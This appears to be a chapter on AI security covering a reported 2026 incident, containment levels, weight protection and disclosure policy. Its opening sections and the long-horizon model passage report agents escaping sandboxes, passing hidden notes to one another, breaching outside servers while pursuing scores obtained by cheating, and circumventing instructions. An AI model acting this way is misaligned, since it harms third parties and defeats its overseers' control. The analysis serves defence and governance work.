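According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the sandboxes all shared a store of software packages, which had its own internet connection. Agents discovered that they could leave notes for one another in the store, and then that they could reach the internet through it. The store therefore connected sandboxes that looked separate on a diagram.

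OpenAI had also left out the safeguards it uses in its products, partly to measure the models' full abilities. It later found that the standard ChatGPT instructions and software could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the test. The company already used programs to monitor models' written reasoning in many training runs, but not in these tests.

The tasks gave the agents a reason to keep looking for a way out. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes. Most agents had already got the answer by cheating but believed the scorer would check how they had obtained it. They kept attacking Hugging Face to pass this check, which OpenAI's version of the scorer did not perform.

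The dates in OpenAI's technical report on the incident show how many chances staff had to stop it.

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged notes through the store and reached the internet | One team noticed, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant the notes were |
| 27 June | Probed the internal network and set off an alert | Responders traced the activity to the test and found the notes; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
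| 4–7 July | Overloaded the store and put it out of service | Rebuilt the store, blocked the routes they knew about and restarted the tests |
| 8 July | Found a new route to the internet and started a new message board | Did not detect it |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face and ran code on 41 of its servers | Did not detect it |
| 19–20 July | Gained control of part of OpenAI's own research network | Responded to an alert, stopped the tests and connected them with the break-in that Hugging Face had announced on 16 July |

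The decision of 27 June is the hardest to understand. Staff may have taken the strange behaviour as a sign that the hacking test was working. The public record doesn't settle this, and *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticises the technical report for including essentially none of the employees' reasoning. The decision to restart on 7 July is easier to understand. Staff had fixed the flaws they knew about, but they had not removed the connection between the sandboxes.

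Three outsiders checked part of this account during six days at OpenAI's offices, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two were from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They focused on the week from 7 to 13 July, so the history of the earlier warnings comes mainly from OpenAI's own disclosures.

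By OpenAI's own estimate, the monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved that monitoring using what it learned from the same incident. A warning also helps only if somebody stops the run, and staff had two weeks' warning in June.

### Tests at other organisations

Anthropic, Meta and Google also had incidents in 2026 involving misconfigured tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that Anthropic and Meta both said their models had hacked real systems during testing before release. Anthropic's models breached three organisations in tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

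OpenAI (2026) describes a mistake at Irregular, a company that tests models for several developers. Irregular told the models they had no internet access, but a wrong setting gave them access. A practice target's invented name happened to match a real website's, and a model broke into the real site, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise. Training the model to follow instructions would not have protected the website's owner, because the model was attacking what it had been told to attack.

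The UK's AI Security Institute, by contrast, deliberately connected its test to the internet so that agents could work more like real attackers. It told the agents which systems were off limits but not how they could use the open internet. The institute found 19 unsanctioned actions, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). They included attempts to create fake online identities. Staff contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it, but the test had started three days earlier.

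### What the retrofit cost

After the break-in, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. Engineers then reviewed each workload and decided which could resume. As of 18 August, a significant number of the workloads involving Astra had yet to move to more secure systems.

OpenAI also paused RL for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It delayed its largest planned RL run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. The company described the cost and delay as great but did not quantify them.

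Only part of this was needed to fix the July failure. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), and Astra's abilities would have required tighter security anyway.

The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the monitoring needs roughly 20 per cent more computing, which OpenAI says it won't charge customers for. At that rate, ten weeks of monitoring uses as much computing as a two-week pause would waste if it left all the monitored computers idle, so monitoring would have to prevent one such pause every ten weeks to save as much computing as it uses. The argument for monitoring from the start depends much more on L in the rule for deciding when to act, which here is the harm to companies such as Hugging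 Face.

### The new rules and the September lapse

By August OpenAI had adopted the principle that no single compromise should open a path to the internet or to its other internal networks. It planned to enforce this with separate barriers around each sandbox and around the whole cluster. The barriers and the monitors also have to be independent of one another. In July the agents had obtained credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, which were among the 956 secrets they could read.

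On 20 September a model in training reached the internet anyway, because of a configuration error. The error had the effect that the August design was supposed to prevent, though it was not strictly a compromise. OpenAI suspended its main training work again, this time for almost two weeks, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*.

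Training resumed on 1 October under a simpler rule that frontier models no longer have live internet access during training. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* announced the rule later that month, and OpenAI repeated it in November. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reported that the models use an offline copy of the web instead. The isolation isn't complete, because some monitoring and testing still needs outside connections.

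Before resuming frontier training, OpenAI had its strongest models attack the new barriers, using hundreds of billions of tokens. The models found ways to escape hardened sandboxes and pass messages between isolated machines, and the company fixed the flaws. These findings are better evidence than a clean result would have been because they show that the models could find flaws, though they may have missed others. In a separate pilot review earlier that year, METR and Redwood discovered a weakness that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had repaired the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

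Other rules deal with failures to respond to alerts. Staff must pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false (see the section on hazard analysis). OpenAI is also specifying who can stop a run and who can approve a restart, and is building tools to end a test automatically if nobody responds. In November it added an automatic halt if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and a way to stop research models within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

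The shutdown is fast, so most of the delay can come from deciding whether an alert is real. Half an hour spent on that decision gives the agents about 50 times as long to act as the shutdown does.

### Whether containment slows safety research

Strict containment stops safety experiments too, so safety researchers have good reason to complain about it. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to its new systems first, which shortened the delay but did not eliminate it. Sealed tests are also less realistic. Models are increasingly able to detect when they are being tested, and an obviously artificial internet may help them do so.

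Some failures appear only in real use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work on a problem for very long periods. Staff told it to post some results only on the company's messaging system, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to post them on GitHub, a website for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a way around its sandbox and posted them there. Earlier models had given up, and OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed the new model's persistence. The company therefore paused access. Before restoring it, the company wrote new tests based on the incident and added a monitor that examines whole sequences of actions.

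This is a strong argument for trying a model with a few users before giving it to many, as long as their use is limited and closely watched, which is itself a form of containment. In ExploitGym, similar persistence went unwatched and ended with an attack on another company.

Biologists can sometimes avoid working with a dangerous virus. To study how it enters cells, they often put its surface protein on a harmless virus, which they can handle at BSL-2. AI researchers could likewise train a weaker model to show the unwanted behavior they want to study, then connect that model to a live service with the owner's permission. Research that only involves reading old transcripts doesn't need a connection to a live service.

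Some experiments would still be slower or impossible, especially at small laboratories that can't afford an offline copy of the web. A weak model may also behave differently from a strong one. These are real losses, but loose containment also led to delays in 2026, when unplanned pauses interrupted safety work along with everything else.

### A level for the coding agent

The review panel defines four levels of its own. It bases them on what the model might be able to do and what its tasks could teach it, because the team can estimate both before the run.

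| Level | When it applies | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model writes text but can't run anything | Records of the run |
| 2 | The model runs code, and tests of similar models suggest that it can't exploit software flaws | A sandbox for each attempt, with outside traffic only through a gateway that staff can close |
| 3 | The model may be able to exploit flaws, or its tasks could teach it to | No outside connection, nowhere for one agent to leave notes for another, monitoring of every attempt, an automatic pause |
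| 4 | A similar model has escaped from level 3, or an escape could cost lives | Separate machines with no link to the company's network; staff check results before carrying them out |

The panel puts the whole run at level 3, although the research lead argues that the 894 ordinary programming tasks belong at level 2 because only the 70 security tasks are about flaws. The same model does both kinds of task, and it can use what it learns from a security task while fixing an ordinary bug. The base model's abilities are also uncertain, so the panel starts at the higher level.

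The research lead then points out that the stronger model failed in all 200 attempts to leave a copy of the sandbox. This offers limited reassurance, because a model that could escape once in 1,000 attempts would still have an 82 per cent chance of failing 200 times in a row. If the agent tries each of the 964 tasks 50 times during the run, it makes 48,200 attempts, and at that rate about 48 would succeed. The team therefore needs a second barrier that would still work if the sandbox failed.

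Level 3 exposes a fault in the existing design. All the sandboxes get software packages from one local server, and agents could use it to leave notes, as OpenAI's agents did. The infrastructure engineer spends four days putting a read-only copy of the packages on every machine and shutting down the server. The scorer is shared too, so she limits each sandbox to sending it a finished program and receiving a number.

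The team also lets the agent stop by reporting that a task is impossible, and gives it credit if the task really is broken. To test whether the agent uses this option honestly, the team adds ten tasks that nobody could solve. Under a new instruction, the night engineer may not dismiss an alert just because the agent was working on a security task.

Level 4 would require a separate cluster, which would take the company two months to set up. The panel decides that this isn't yet justified, because the agent handles no dangerous materials and has never got out. The panel will move the project to level 4 if the agent leaves its sandbox in any of the tests planned for every fifth day, even if the second barrier stops it.

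The run restarts from the saved version of the model. While checking the new barriers, the malware engineer notices that the team keeps its saved models on a server that 40 employees can read. The agent can't reach that server, but any of those employees, or anyone who steals one of their passwords, could copy the agent and run it somewhere with no containment.

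## Protecting model weights and the development process

Before the coding-agent team can protect its saved models, it has to say who might try to copy them. Nuclear security starts the same way, with a document called a design basis threat that describes the attacker a site must be able to withstand. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, has had one in its rules since 1979. The NRC says plant owners must be able to defend against this attacker with "high assurance".

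The current rule, eCFR's *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope*, describes trained attackers who are willing to die. They carry automatic weapons and explosives, travel by land or water, and may come through several entrances at once. An employee may help them by disabling alarms or passing on information. The rule also covers vehicle bombs, insiders and cyber attacks. The number of attackers and other details are secret. The owner uses this description to decide where to put barriers and how many guards to hire.

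The description also limits what the owner has to do. World Nuclear News' *NRC updates terrorism regulations* notes that it excludes attacks from the air. The NRC considered defending against those mainly a job for the military and other agencies. Under a separate rule, owners need not design their plants to withstand an attack by an enemy state.

After the attacks of September 2001, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered existing plants in April 2003 to prepare for a stronger attack, according to its *Design Basis Threat* (2005), so those plants had to retrofit. In 2009 the NRC told designers of new reactors to assess what would happen if a large airliner hit, but it didn't make owners rebuild old reactors.

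A company or regulator may be tempted to plan only for attackers it can afford to stop. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff had removed some weapons from a draft description of the threat nuclear plants must defend against after the industry objected. The auditors said this gave the appearance that the NRC had considered what the industry found feasible as well as what terrorists might do.

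### RAND's five levels

RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which lists 38 ways to steal weights and sorts attackers into five classes. The report defines a security level meant to stop each class, and each level includes the measures from the levels below.

| Level | Attacker | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Two-factor login, access records, regular software updates |
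| 2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights encrypted on servers and never kept on laptops; outside experts test the defences |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and the company's own staff | A few central copies, restricted ways of using them, background checks |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on outgoing data, about 100 security staff |
| 5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A network with no outside connection, at most 50 gigabytes leaving it each month |

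The higher levels also need independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. Level 3 needs two layers, level 4 needs four and level 5 needs eight.

The levels are based on expert judgement, and nobody has tested them by measuring thefts. RAND's experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2, but some thought level 3 would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. A company can use the levels to find gaps in its defences, but meeting a level doesn't guarantee that its weights are safe from the attackers that level is meant to stop.

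### Why level 5 takes years

In 2024 RAND judged that security level 5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first draft of the requirements in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They belong to a task force that wants AI companies, by 2028 or 2029, to be able to reach level 5 within six months of deciding to. The standard is meant to withstand an attacker with up to $1 billion to spend and abilities comparable to those of 1,000 experts who are years ahead of public knowledge.

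The draft concentrates on measures that a company can't add quickly, such as shielding buildings against radio leaks, leaving out windows where safety codes allow, and designing certain security features into chips before manufacture. The weights would be kept in "enclaves", each inside a single building, and any transfer above a set limit would have to be made on an encrypted disk. Thiergart and colleagues accept that this might make training one model across several sites infeasible.

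Senior security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the draft, but being listed as contributors doesn't mean they endorse all of it. The draft treats a misbehaving model as a kind of insider threat but doesn't yet include measures designed for that threat.

Level 5 requires more of AI companies than the NRC requires of power companies, which can leave defense against hostile states to the government. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private background checks are enough against a hostile state. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national effort to reach the level, which seems more realistic than expecting companies to manage it alone.

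### Where developers stand

There is little public evidence on developers' security. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues found that some developers promise to protect weights against criminal gangs and insiders, roughly level 3, while others have made no public commitment. They knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. But RAND counted at least one leak of a leading model, and arguably two, involving models from Meta and Mistral. In both cases, the files spread after the developer had shared them with outsiders.

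The lack of confirmed thefts is only weakly reassuring, because national security experts told RAND that most state attacks they knew of had never become public.

In *Security*, a talk from May 2025, a co-leader of the level 5 task force said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops. A company that allows this does not meet level 2, however much it has spent on other security measures.

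Anthropic has been more specific than most about its security. When it adopted its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, it described more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval and limits on outgoing data. But about a week earlier, as the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt pointed out, it had narrowed the range of insiders the standard was meant to stop. The narrower standard may have been a more honest account of what the company could do, but narrowing it just before announcing that it had been met invites the criticism that the auditors made of the NRC.

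### What to build in

A thief needs only the worst-guarded copy of a model, so a company should keep few copies. At security level 3, RAND would let only 20 people make new ones. A company that starts limiting copies late has to find forgotten ones and rewrite programs that rely on a local copy. Keeping the number of copies low is also harder once a model has customers. *CloakLM* (2026) points out that companies often run finished models on rented chips in shared data centres, but usually train them on more tightly controlled machines.

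Most staff can use a model without being able to read its weights. A narrow interface might accept text and return only the model's reply, and researchers who need to train the model could have a separate interface. Introducing these restricted interfaces late disrupts research because many popular tools for debugging models or studying their inner workings require full access to the weights.

A limit on outgoing data protects the weights even if someone gets past the other defences. RAND gives the example of a research server that can send out 400 kilobytes an hour. That is about 3.5 gigabytes a year, so copying a model of one terabyte (1,000 gigabytes) would take about 285 years. But *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) shows that thieves could make the files much smaller, so the limit needs a wide margin. Even if they compressed the model to a tenth of its size, copying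 it would take more than 28 years.

The same limit would not work for a busy public service. One that produces 100,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes each, sends out a terabyte of text in a month. RAND's experts disagreed strongly about whether such limits were useful or practical. They look most useful for models that are still in development, as long as engineers plan for them early, because a limit added later would interrupt backups, large logs and any training shared between sites.

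With two-person approval, one dishonest employee or one stolen password isn't enough to copy the weights or change the code that guards them. At level 4, RAND adds a delay of at least 24 hours before those code changes take effect, so a thief with several employees' passwords can't propose and approve a change overnight. Adopting two-person approval late slows urgent repairs and breaks automatic jobs that run under one person's account. A company should exempt the command that pauses a run.

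Hardware protection keeps the weights encrypted except inside a protected part of the chip, which runs only approved code. Someone who takes over the rest of the computer can't read them. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed this was a promising next step. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests that hardware protection could also help countries verify promises about how they use their models. Thiergart and colleagues warn that current commercial chips have gaps, and that chip makers don't claim to stop physical attacks. A company that wants better protection later may have to replace its chips.

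### Insiders and separation of knowledge

None of these measures protects what employees know. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that the methods behind a model are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that someone can give away a valuable idea in a short conversation. The usual remedy is to limit what each person learns to what their work requires.

In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and software. He had pasted material into a notes program on his work laptop, saved it as PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. A limit designed to stop someone from copying a terabyte of weights would not have caught him, because he took only a few thousand pages.

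Limiting what each worker knows can also make work more dangerous. During the Second World War, workers at the Oak Ridge uranium plant in Tennessee didn't know what they were handling, so they were unaware that storing too much of it together could start a chain reaction. The physicist Richard Feynman later recalled that he had to insist on telling them so that they could work safely. Similarly, a night engineer in an AI laboratory needs to know what a model can do, though she may not need to know how it was trained.

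If a company introduces separation late, staff lose access to documents and meetings they depend on, and they still remember what they have read.

### What official guidance asks for

Three official documents give more general advice on building AI securely. Cyber security agencies from 18 countries, led by Britain's, issued *Guidelines for secure AI system development* in November 2023. Britain then wrote a voluntary code of practice, which the European standards body ETSI developed into the standard EN 304 223. In July 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published SP 800-218A, which adds advice on generative AI to NIST's existing guidance on secure software.

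| Document | What it asks for at the design stage | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| UK-led guidelines | Train staff about threats, model the threats to the system, and weigh security when choosing a model | No |
| ETSI standard | Much the same, as formal requirements, and a design that lets people oversee the system | Only if a law or contract requires it |
| NIST profile | Set security requirements, include attacks specific to AI in the threat model, and plan separate protection for weights | Only if a contract requires it |

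The three documents mostly agree, and all treat security as part of the design, as Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle did. The NIST profile covers model weights in the most detail. The British code behind the ETSI standard excludes systems that academics build only for research, so a university team building one would follow the code only by choice.

None of them specifies how strong an attacker a company should prepare for. RAND's levels do, and that is their main advantage. The EU goes a little further. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect them adequately against cyber attacks. The voluntary code that accompanies it asks companies to state which attackers their security is meant to stop, a statement close to a design basis threat.

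### Costs and replies

Security measures slow research, and they may slow safety researchers most because they often need to look inside a model. RAND suggests giving these researchers full access on an isolated network, with no way to carry data out. They could still do most of their work, but it would be slower and harder to share. A company can limit these drawbacks by applying the strictest rules only to models whose theft would do serious harm.

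Tighter security can also shut out independent reviewers. RAND's level 4 forbids all outside access to the weights. Reviewers can still query a model through a narrow interface, or work on the company's premises, as METR and Redwood did after the Hugging Face break-in, but the company then decides what they see. Separating knowledge within the company creates a similar problem, since fewer employees know enough to recognise and report wrongdoing.

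The third drawback is suspicion of foreign staff. Ding was a Chinese citizen, and some managers may decide to keep Chinese researchers away from important work. American universities have already experienced the effects of such suspicion. From 2018 to 2022, the Justice Department's China Initiative investigated many scientists with links to China, and several prosecutions collapsed. In a survey of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent in the United States, published by Yu Xie and colleagues in 2023, 72 per cent said they did not feel safe as academic researchers. The respondents may have been unusually worried, but AI companies depend heavily on researchers born in China and would suffer if they drove many away.

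Nationality is also a poor guide to who will betray an employer. Robert Hanssen of the FBI and Ana Montes of the Defense Intelligence Agency, two of the most damaging spies in American history, were American citizens who had passed official vetting. Two-person approval and limits on copying apply equally to everyone and don't require managers to guess who is loyal. Some level 5 rules are harder to apply fairly, such as the requirement that staff with greater access report foreign contacts, which is a much heavier burden for someone whose parents live abroad.

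### What to fund first

The coding-agent team writes its own design basis threat. It covers an outsider who has stolen an employee's password, one employee acting alone, and the agent itself, which might find a password during training. The team leaves out governments that target the company specifically, and tells the chief executive so in writing.

The infrastructure engineer has four weeks to spend on protecting the saved models. The team guesses that each of the 40 accounts that can read them has a 1 per cent chance a year of being compromised. The chance that at least one is compromised in a year is then 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33 per cent. The team also assumes that a thief with one account has a 20 per cent chance of getting a second person's approval, by deceit or with another stolen password, and that a limit on outgoing data would stop nine thefts in ten.

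| Measure | Engineer's time | Chance of theft in a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 33% |
| Cut the number of readers from 40 to five | One week | 5% |
| Require two people to open a saved model | Two weeks | 7% |
| Limit outgoing data | Four weeks | 3% |

The limit is the best single measure, but it would use the whole budget. The other two measures together take three weeks and reduce the chance to about 1 per cent. The team cuts the number of readers first because that achieves the most per week of work. Having fewer readers also makes two-person approval more reliable, since an approver who gets requests from 40 people every day will soon stop checking them.

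The engineer spends the fourth week looking for forgotten copies and finds two, either of which would have made the calculation worthless. One is on the laptop of someone who left the project in the spring.

The other 35 people can still use the models through an interface, but each spends about a day rewriting programs that used to read the files directly. That adds up to seven weeks of work, more than the engineer's time budget. The company could have avoided this work by setting up the interface before anyone wrote those programs.

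A different attacker would change the order. A state might take over the storage server itself. It then wouldn't need anyone's password or approval, and of the three, only the limit on outgoing data would still be likely to help. The chief executive agrees to pay for the limit next quarter. The research lead then asks whether it is worth the money, because two colleagues want to publish the agent's weights with the research paper.

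## Deciding what to publish and who gets access

Nobody needs to steal weights that anyone can download, so the coding-agent team has to decide what to publish before the chief executive pays for a limit on outgoing data. The team could release the paper, the code, the tasks and the weights separately. Computer security researchers have made similar choices for decades, and many follow a procedure called coordinated vulnerability disclosure:

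1. **Private report.** Someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker and includes enough evidence to reproduce it. If the flaw affects many products, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can pass the report to every company concerned.
2. **Time to repair.** The maker confirms the flaw, then writes and tests a patch. Meanwhile, everybody keeps the flaw secret.
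3. **Publication.** The maker releases the patch. The finder publishes the details at the same time or a few weeks later, so that users can install the patch first.

A publication deadline stops a software maker from ignoring a reported flaw. The CERT Coordination Center normally publishes after 45 days, and Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives makers 90 days to fix them. Finders may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw.

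In 2008 Dan Kaminsky, an American security researcher, found a flaw in the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Attackers could have used it to send people to false websites. Software makers met secretly in March and released their patches together on 8 July. Kaminsky planned to explain the flaw in August, but other researchers worked it out and the details became public within two weeks. Attackers can get clues about a flaw from its patch, so the flaw seldom stays secret for long once the patch is released.

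### Why software is a special case

In 2019 OpenAI feared misuse of GPT-2, a model that wrote plausible text, so it released the model in stages over nine months. The company compared this to responsible disclosure in computer security. Critics also drew on computer security, arguing that defenders needed the model and that attackers could build their own. Two students at Brown University rebuilt the model to show that withholding it was futile.

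Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warned against assuming that the arguments for publishing software flaws also apply to AI. Publication helps attackers if they can use the knowledge but would not have discovered it themselves. It helps defenders if an effective remedy exists and can reach the people who need it. Software flaws favour publication because the software's maker can often write a patch within weeks, remove the flaw completely and update users' software automatically. Attackers may also discover the flaw themselves.

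Other flaws are much harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the lock system. AI can exploit social habits that nobody can patch, such as recognising people by voice. Criminals have used it to imitate a chief executive's voice over the telephone. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases. Their argument was conceptual, and they deliberately left out the other benefits of publication, such as scientific progress.

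By 2026 the argument fitted some AI risks better than others. Fake voices still couldn't be patched, but models that can find and exploit software flaws do much of their damage in software, where patches work best. As O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) point out in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, defenders can use the same ability to find and repair flaws. A laboratory could run such a model on important software and report the flaws privately before giving anyone else the model.

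However, maintainers may not be able to fix flaws as fast as a model finds them. Suppose a model finds 60 flaws in a program whose volunteer maintainers can fix five a month. After 90 days they will have fixed 15, and publishing all 60 would expose the 45 that remain. The laboratory would have to report the worst flaws first, supply tested repairs and allow more time for the rest. Some hospital equipment also goes years without an update, even when a patch exists.

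If someone finds a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, the developer can fix a hosted model for all users at once but can't fix copies that people have already downloaded.

### The bird flu papers

When the Rotterdam and Wisconsin teams tried to publish their experiments on bird flu, there was no equivalent of a software patch to wait for. Ron Fouchier had already described the Rotterdam results at a conference in Malta in September 2011. That December, the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work.

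But scientists who monitored flu in birds might need those details, and there was no workable system for sharing them only with those scientists. In January 2012 leading flu researchers began a voluntary pause in such experiments, which lasted a year. In March the board examined revised versions of both papers and reversed its advice. It voted unanimously for publishing the Wisconsin paper and 12 to six for publishing the Rotterdam paper. The revisions had made clear that the Rotterdam virus was less deadly to ferrets than early reports suggested. Michael Osterholm, a board member who voted against publishing the Rotterdam paper, complained that officials had designed the meeting to produce that outcome. *Nature* published the Wisconsin paper in May and *Science* published the Rotterdam paper in June.

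In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues credit the board's intervention and the pause with giving governments time to develop new safety standards. But the review came too late to prevent the main danger, because the altered viruses already existed and redacting a paper could not stop one from escaping. Journal reviewers and a conference audience also knew some of the results. A committee that had seen the plans before the work began could have asked for a safer experiment.

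### Repairing DNA screening before publication

Companies that make DNA to order usually check whether an order contains the gene for a dangerous protein. In October 2023, while preparing for a workshop at the University of Washington, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft worked with the biochemist David Baker to design variants of ricin, a poison, using AI. They tested whether four DNA companies' screening would catch the variants. Nearly all went undetected, according to The Tech (2025). The biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council, who attended the workshop, advised the researchers not to distribute their paper.

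The researchers followed the computer security procedure instead. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes ten months of confidential work with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers. The researchers tested screening programs on roughly 76,000 designs based on 72 harmful proteins, and the programs' makers used the results to improve them. The researchers delayed publication until the fixes were widely used.

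Ticong (2025) reported in *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* that one program flagged only about 23 per cent of the variants before the repairs. Afterwards, the programs flagged 72 per cent on average. The improvement is large, but the figures aren't strictly comparable because the first is for one program and the second is an average. The repaired programs missed only about 3 per cent of the variants most likely to work as toxins. The work took place entirely on computers, as Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* notes, so nobody knows how many variants would have been poisonous.

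Microsoft Research lists a preprint about the project from December 2024, about 14 months after the workshop. *Science* published the full paper, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), on 2 October 2025.

Some of the people the researchers consulted wanted full transparency so that other scientists could repeat the work, while others wanted the researchers to limit what they revealed. The researchers published the paper but gave the sensitive data and code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation. IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by how dangerous it is. Applicants state who they are, where they work and what they want the material for, and a committee of experts decides whether to grant access. Successful applicants sign a confidentiality agreement.

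The arrangement also allows IBBIS to release material once the danger has passed, and provides for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft funded an endowment to keep it running. The bird flu board had no such system in 2012.

In a July 2026 follow-up, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues found that the repaired programs, two of them after further upgrades, were effective against current design tools. They expect the programs to become less effective as design tools improve. Several of the researchers work for companies that make or use screening programs, so an independent test would be valuable.

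This transfer from computer security worked because the case met Shevlane and Dafoe's conditions. The weakness was in software, only a few makers had to repair it, and they were willing to cooperate. But the repair helps only where companies screen their orders, and Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (June 2026) described most screening as voluntary and uneven. No one knows whether the repair has prevented an attack.

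### What a laboratory can release

An AI laboratory has several options between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

| Option | What outsiders get | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | The paper, code, data and any weights | Anyone can check the work and build on it | Nobody can reverse it |
| Delay | The same material, later | Time to test the model or prepare defences | Achieves little if nobody uses the time |
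| Partial publication | The findings without the most dangerous details | Other scientists learn of the result | They can't fully check it |
| Vetted access | The model or data, for approved people | Defenders and reviewers can work with it | Somebody has to judge the applicants |
| Open weights | A model they can run and change, often without its training data | Users don't depend on the developer | Users can remove the safeguards |
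| No publication | Nothing | The laboratory can still publish later | Errors may go unnoticed |

Different parts of a release help different people. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that a paper's ideas matter most to skilled groups that could not quite have found them alone. Code helps less skilled users, and weights help people who can't afford to train a model. A laboratory worried about small criminal groups may therefore be able to publish its ideas but withhold the weights. If it is worried about a hostile state, the ideas may be the more dangerous part.

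A laboratory can publish later but can't take a publication back, so it makes sense to start with a narrow release when the danger is uncertain. Any delay in wider release should have a purpose and an end date. OpenAI at first withheld the largest version of GPT-2, then published it in November 2019, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. This shows that a developer can relax a restriction when the feared harm doesn't appear, though it doesn't prove that the delay was unnecessary.

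Developers were also using vetted access for cyber tools by 2026. OpenAI's scheme for approved defenders could give them a head start on fixing flaws. But the Frontier Model Forum warns that people can pass identity checks with stolen identities, that checks may exclude legitimate anonymous users, and that monitoring becomes harder as access expands. Small organisations and the volunteers who maintain widely used software may also struggle to qualify. Organisers of these schemes should publish how many flaws their members have fixed and how often they have caught misuse.

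### Who decides, and whom to warn

Wasil and colleagues propose that AI laboratories set up a review board, with members from the safety, governance and security teams, to advise on major releases. They expected the board to examine only three to ten decisions in full, so the work should be manageable. Researchers would also fill in a questionnaire about possible harms and alternatives to full disclosure, an idea that comes partly from the checklists pilots and surgeons use. However, the questionnaire can become a formality, and board members may fear retaliation if they oppose a release that their managers want.

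The third proposal, "responsive release", deals with scientists' fear of losing credit. A team writes up a risky finding, adds a secure record of the date and stores the paper privately. It publishes when another team reports something similar, or after a set time if nobody does. Robert Hooke did something like this in the 1670s, when he published his law of springs as an anagram and explained it later. Somebody has to judge whether two findings are similar enough to trigger publication, and a company could use the system to hide embarrassing results. An outside member of the review board should therefore be able to see every stored paper.

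A laboratory may need to warn the government about a dangerous ability even if it publishes nothing. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) describes how such a warning could fail in the United States. A junior official might not know whom to tell, or senior officials might not recognise the danger.

O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, who interviewed 66 experts, propose that companies and independent researchers report dangerous AI abilities to a coordinator within government. Before the abilities became public, the coordinator would alert the agencies and businesses able to respond. If a model became much better at designing pathogens, for example, DNA companies could improve their screening. The proposal borrows from vulnerability disclosure, but it mainly gives people time to prepare other defences, because the coordinator can't send out a patch that removes the ability from every model.

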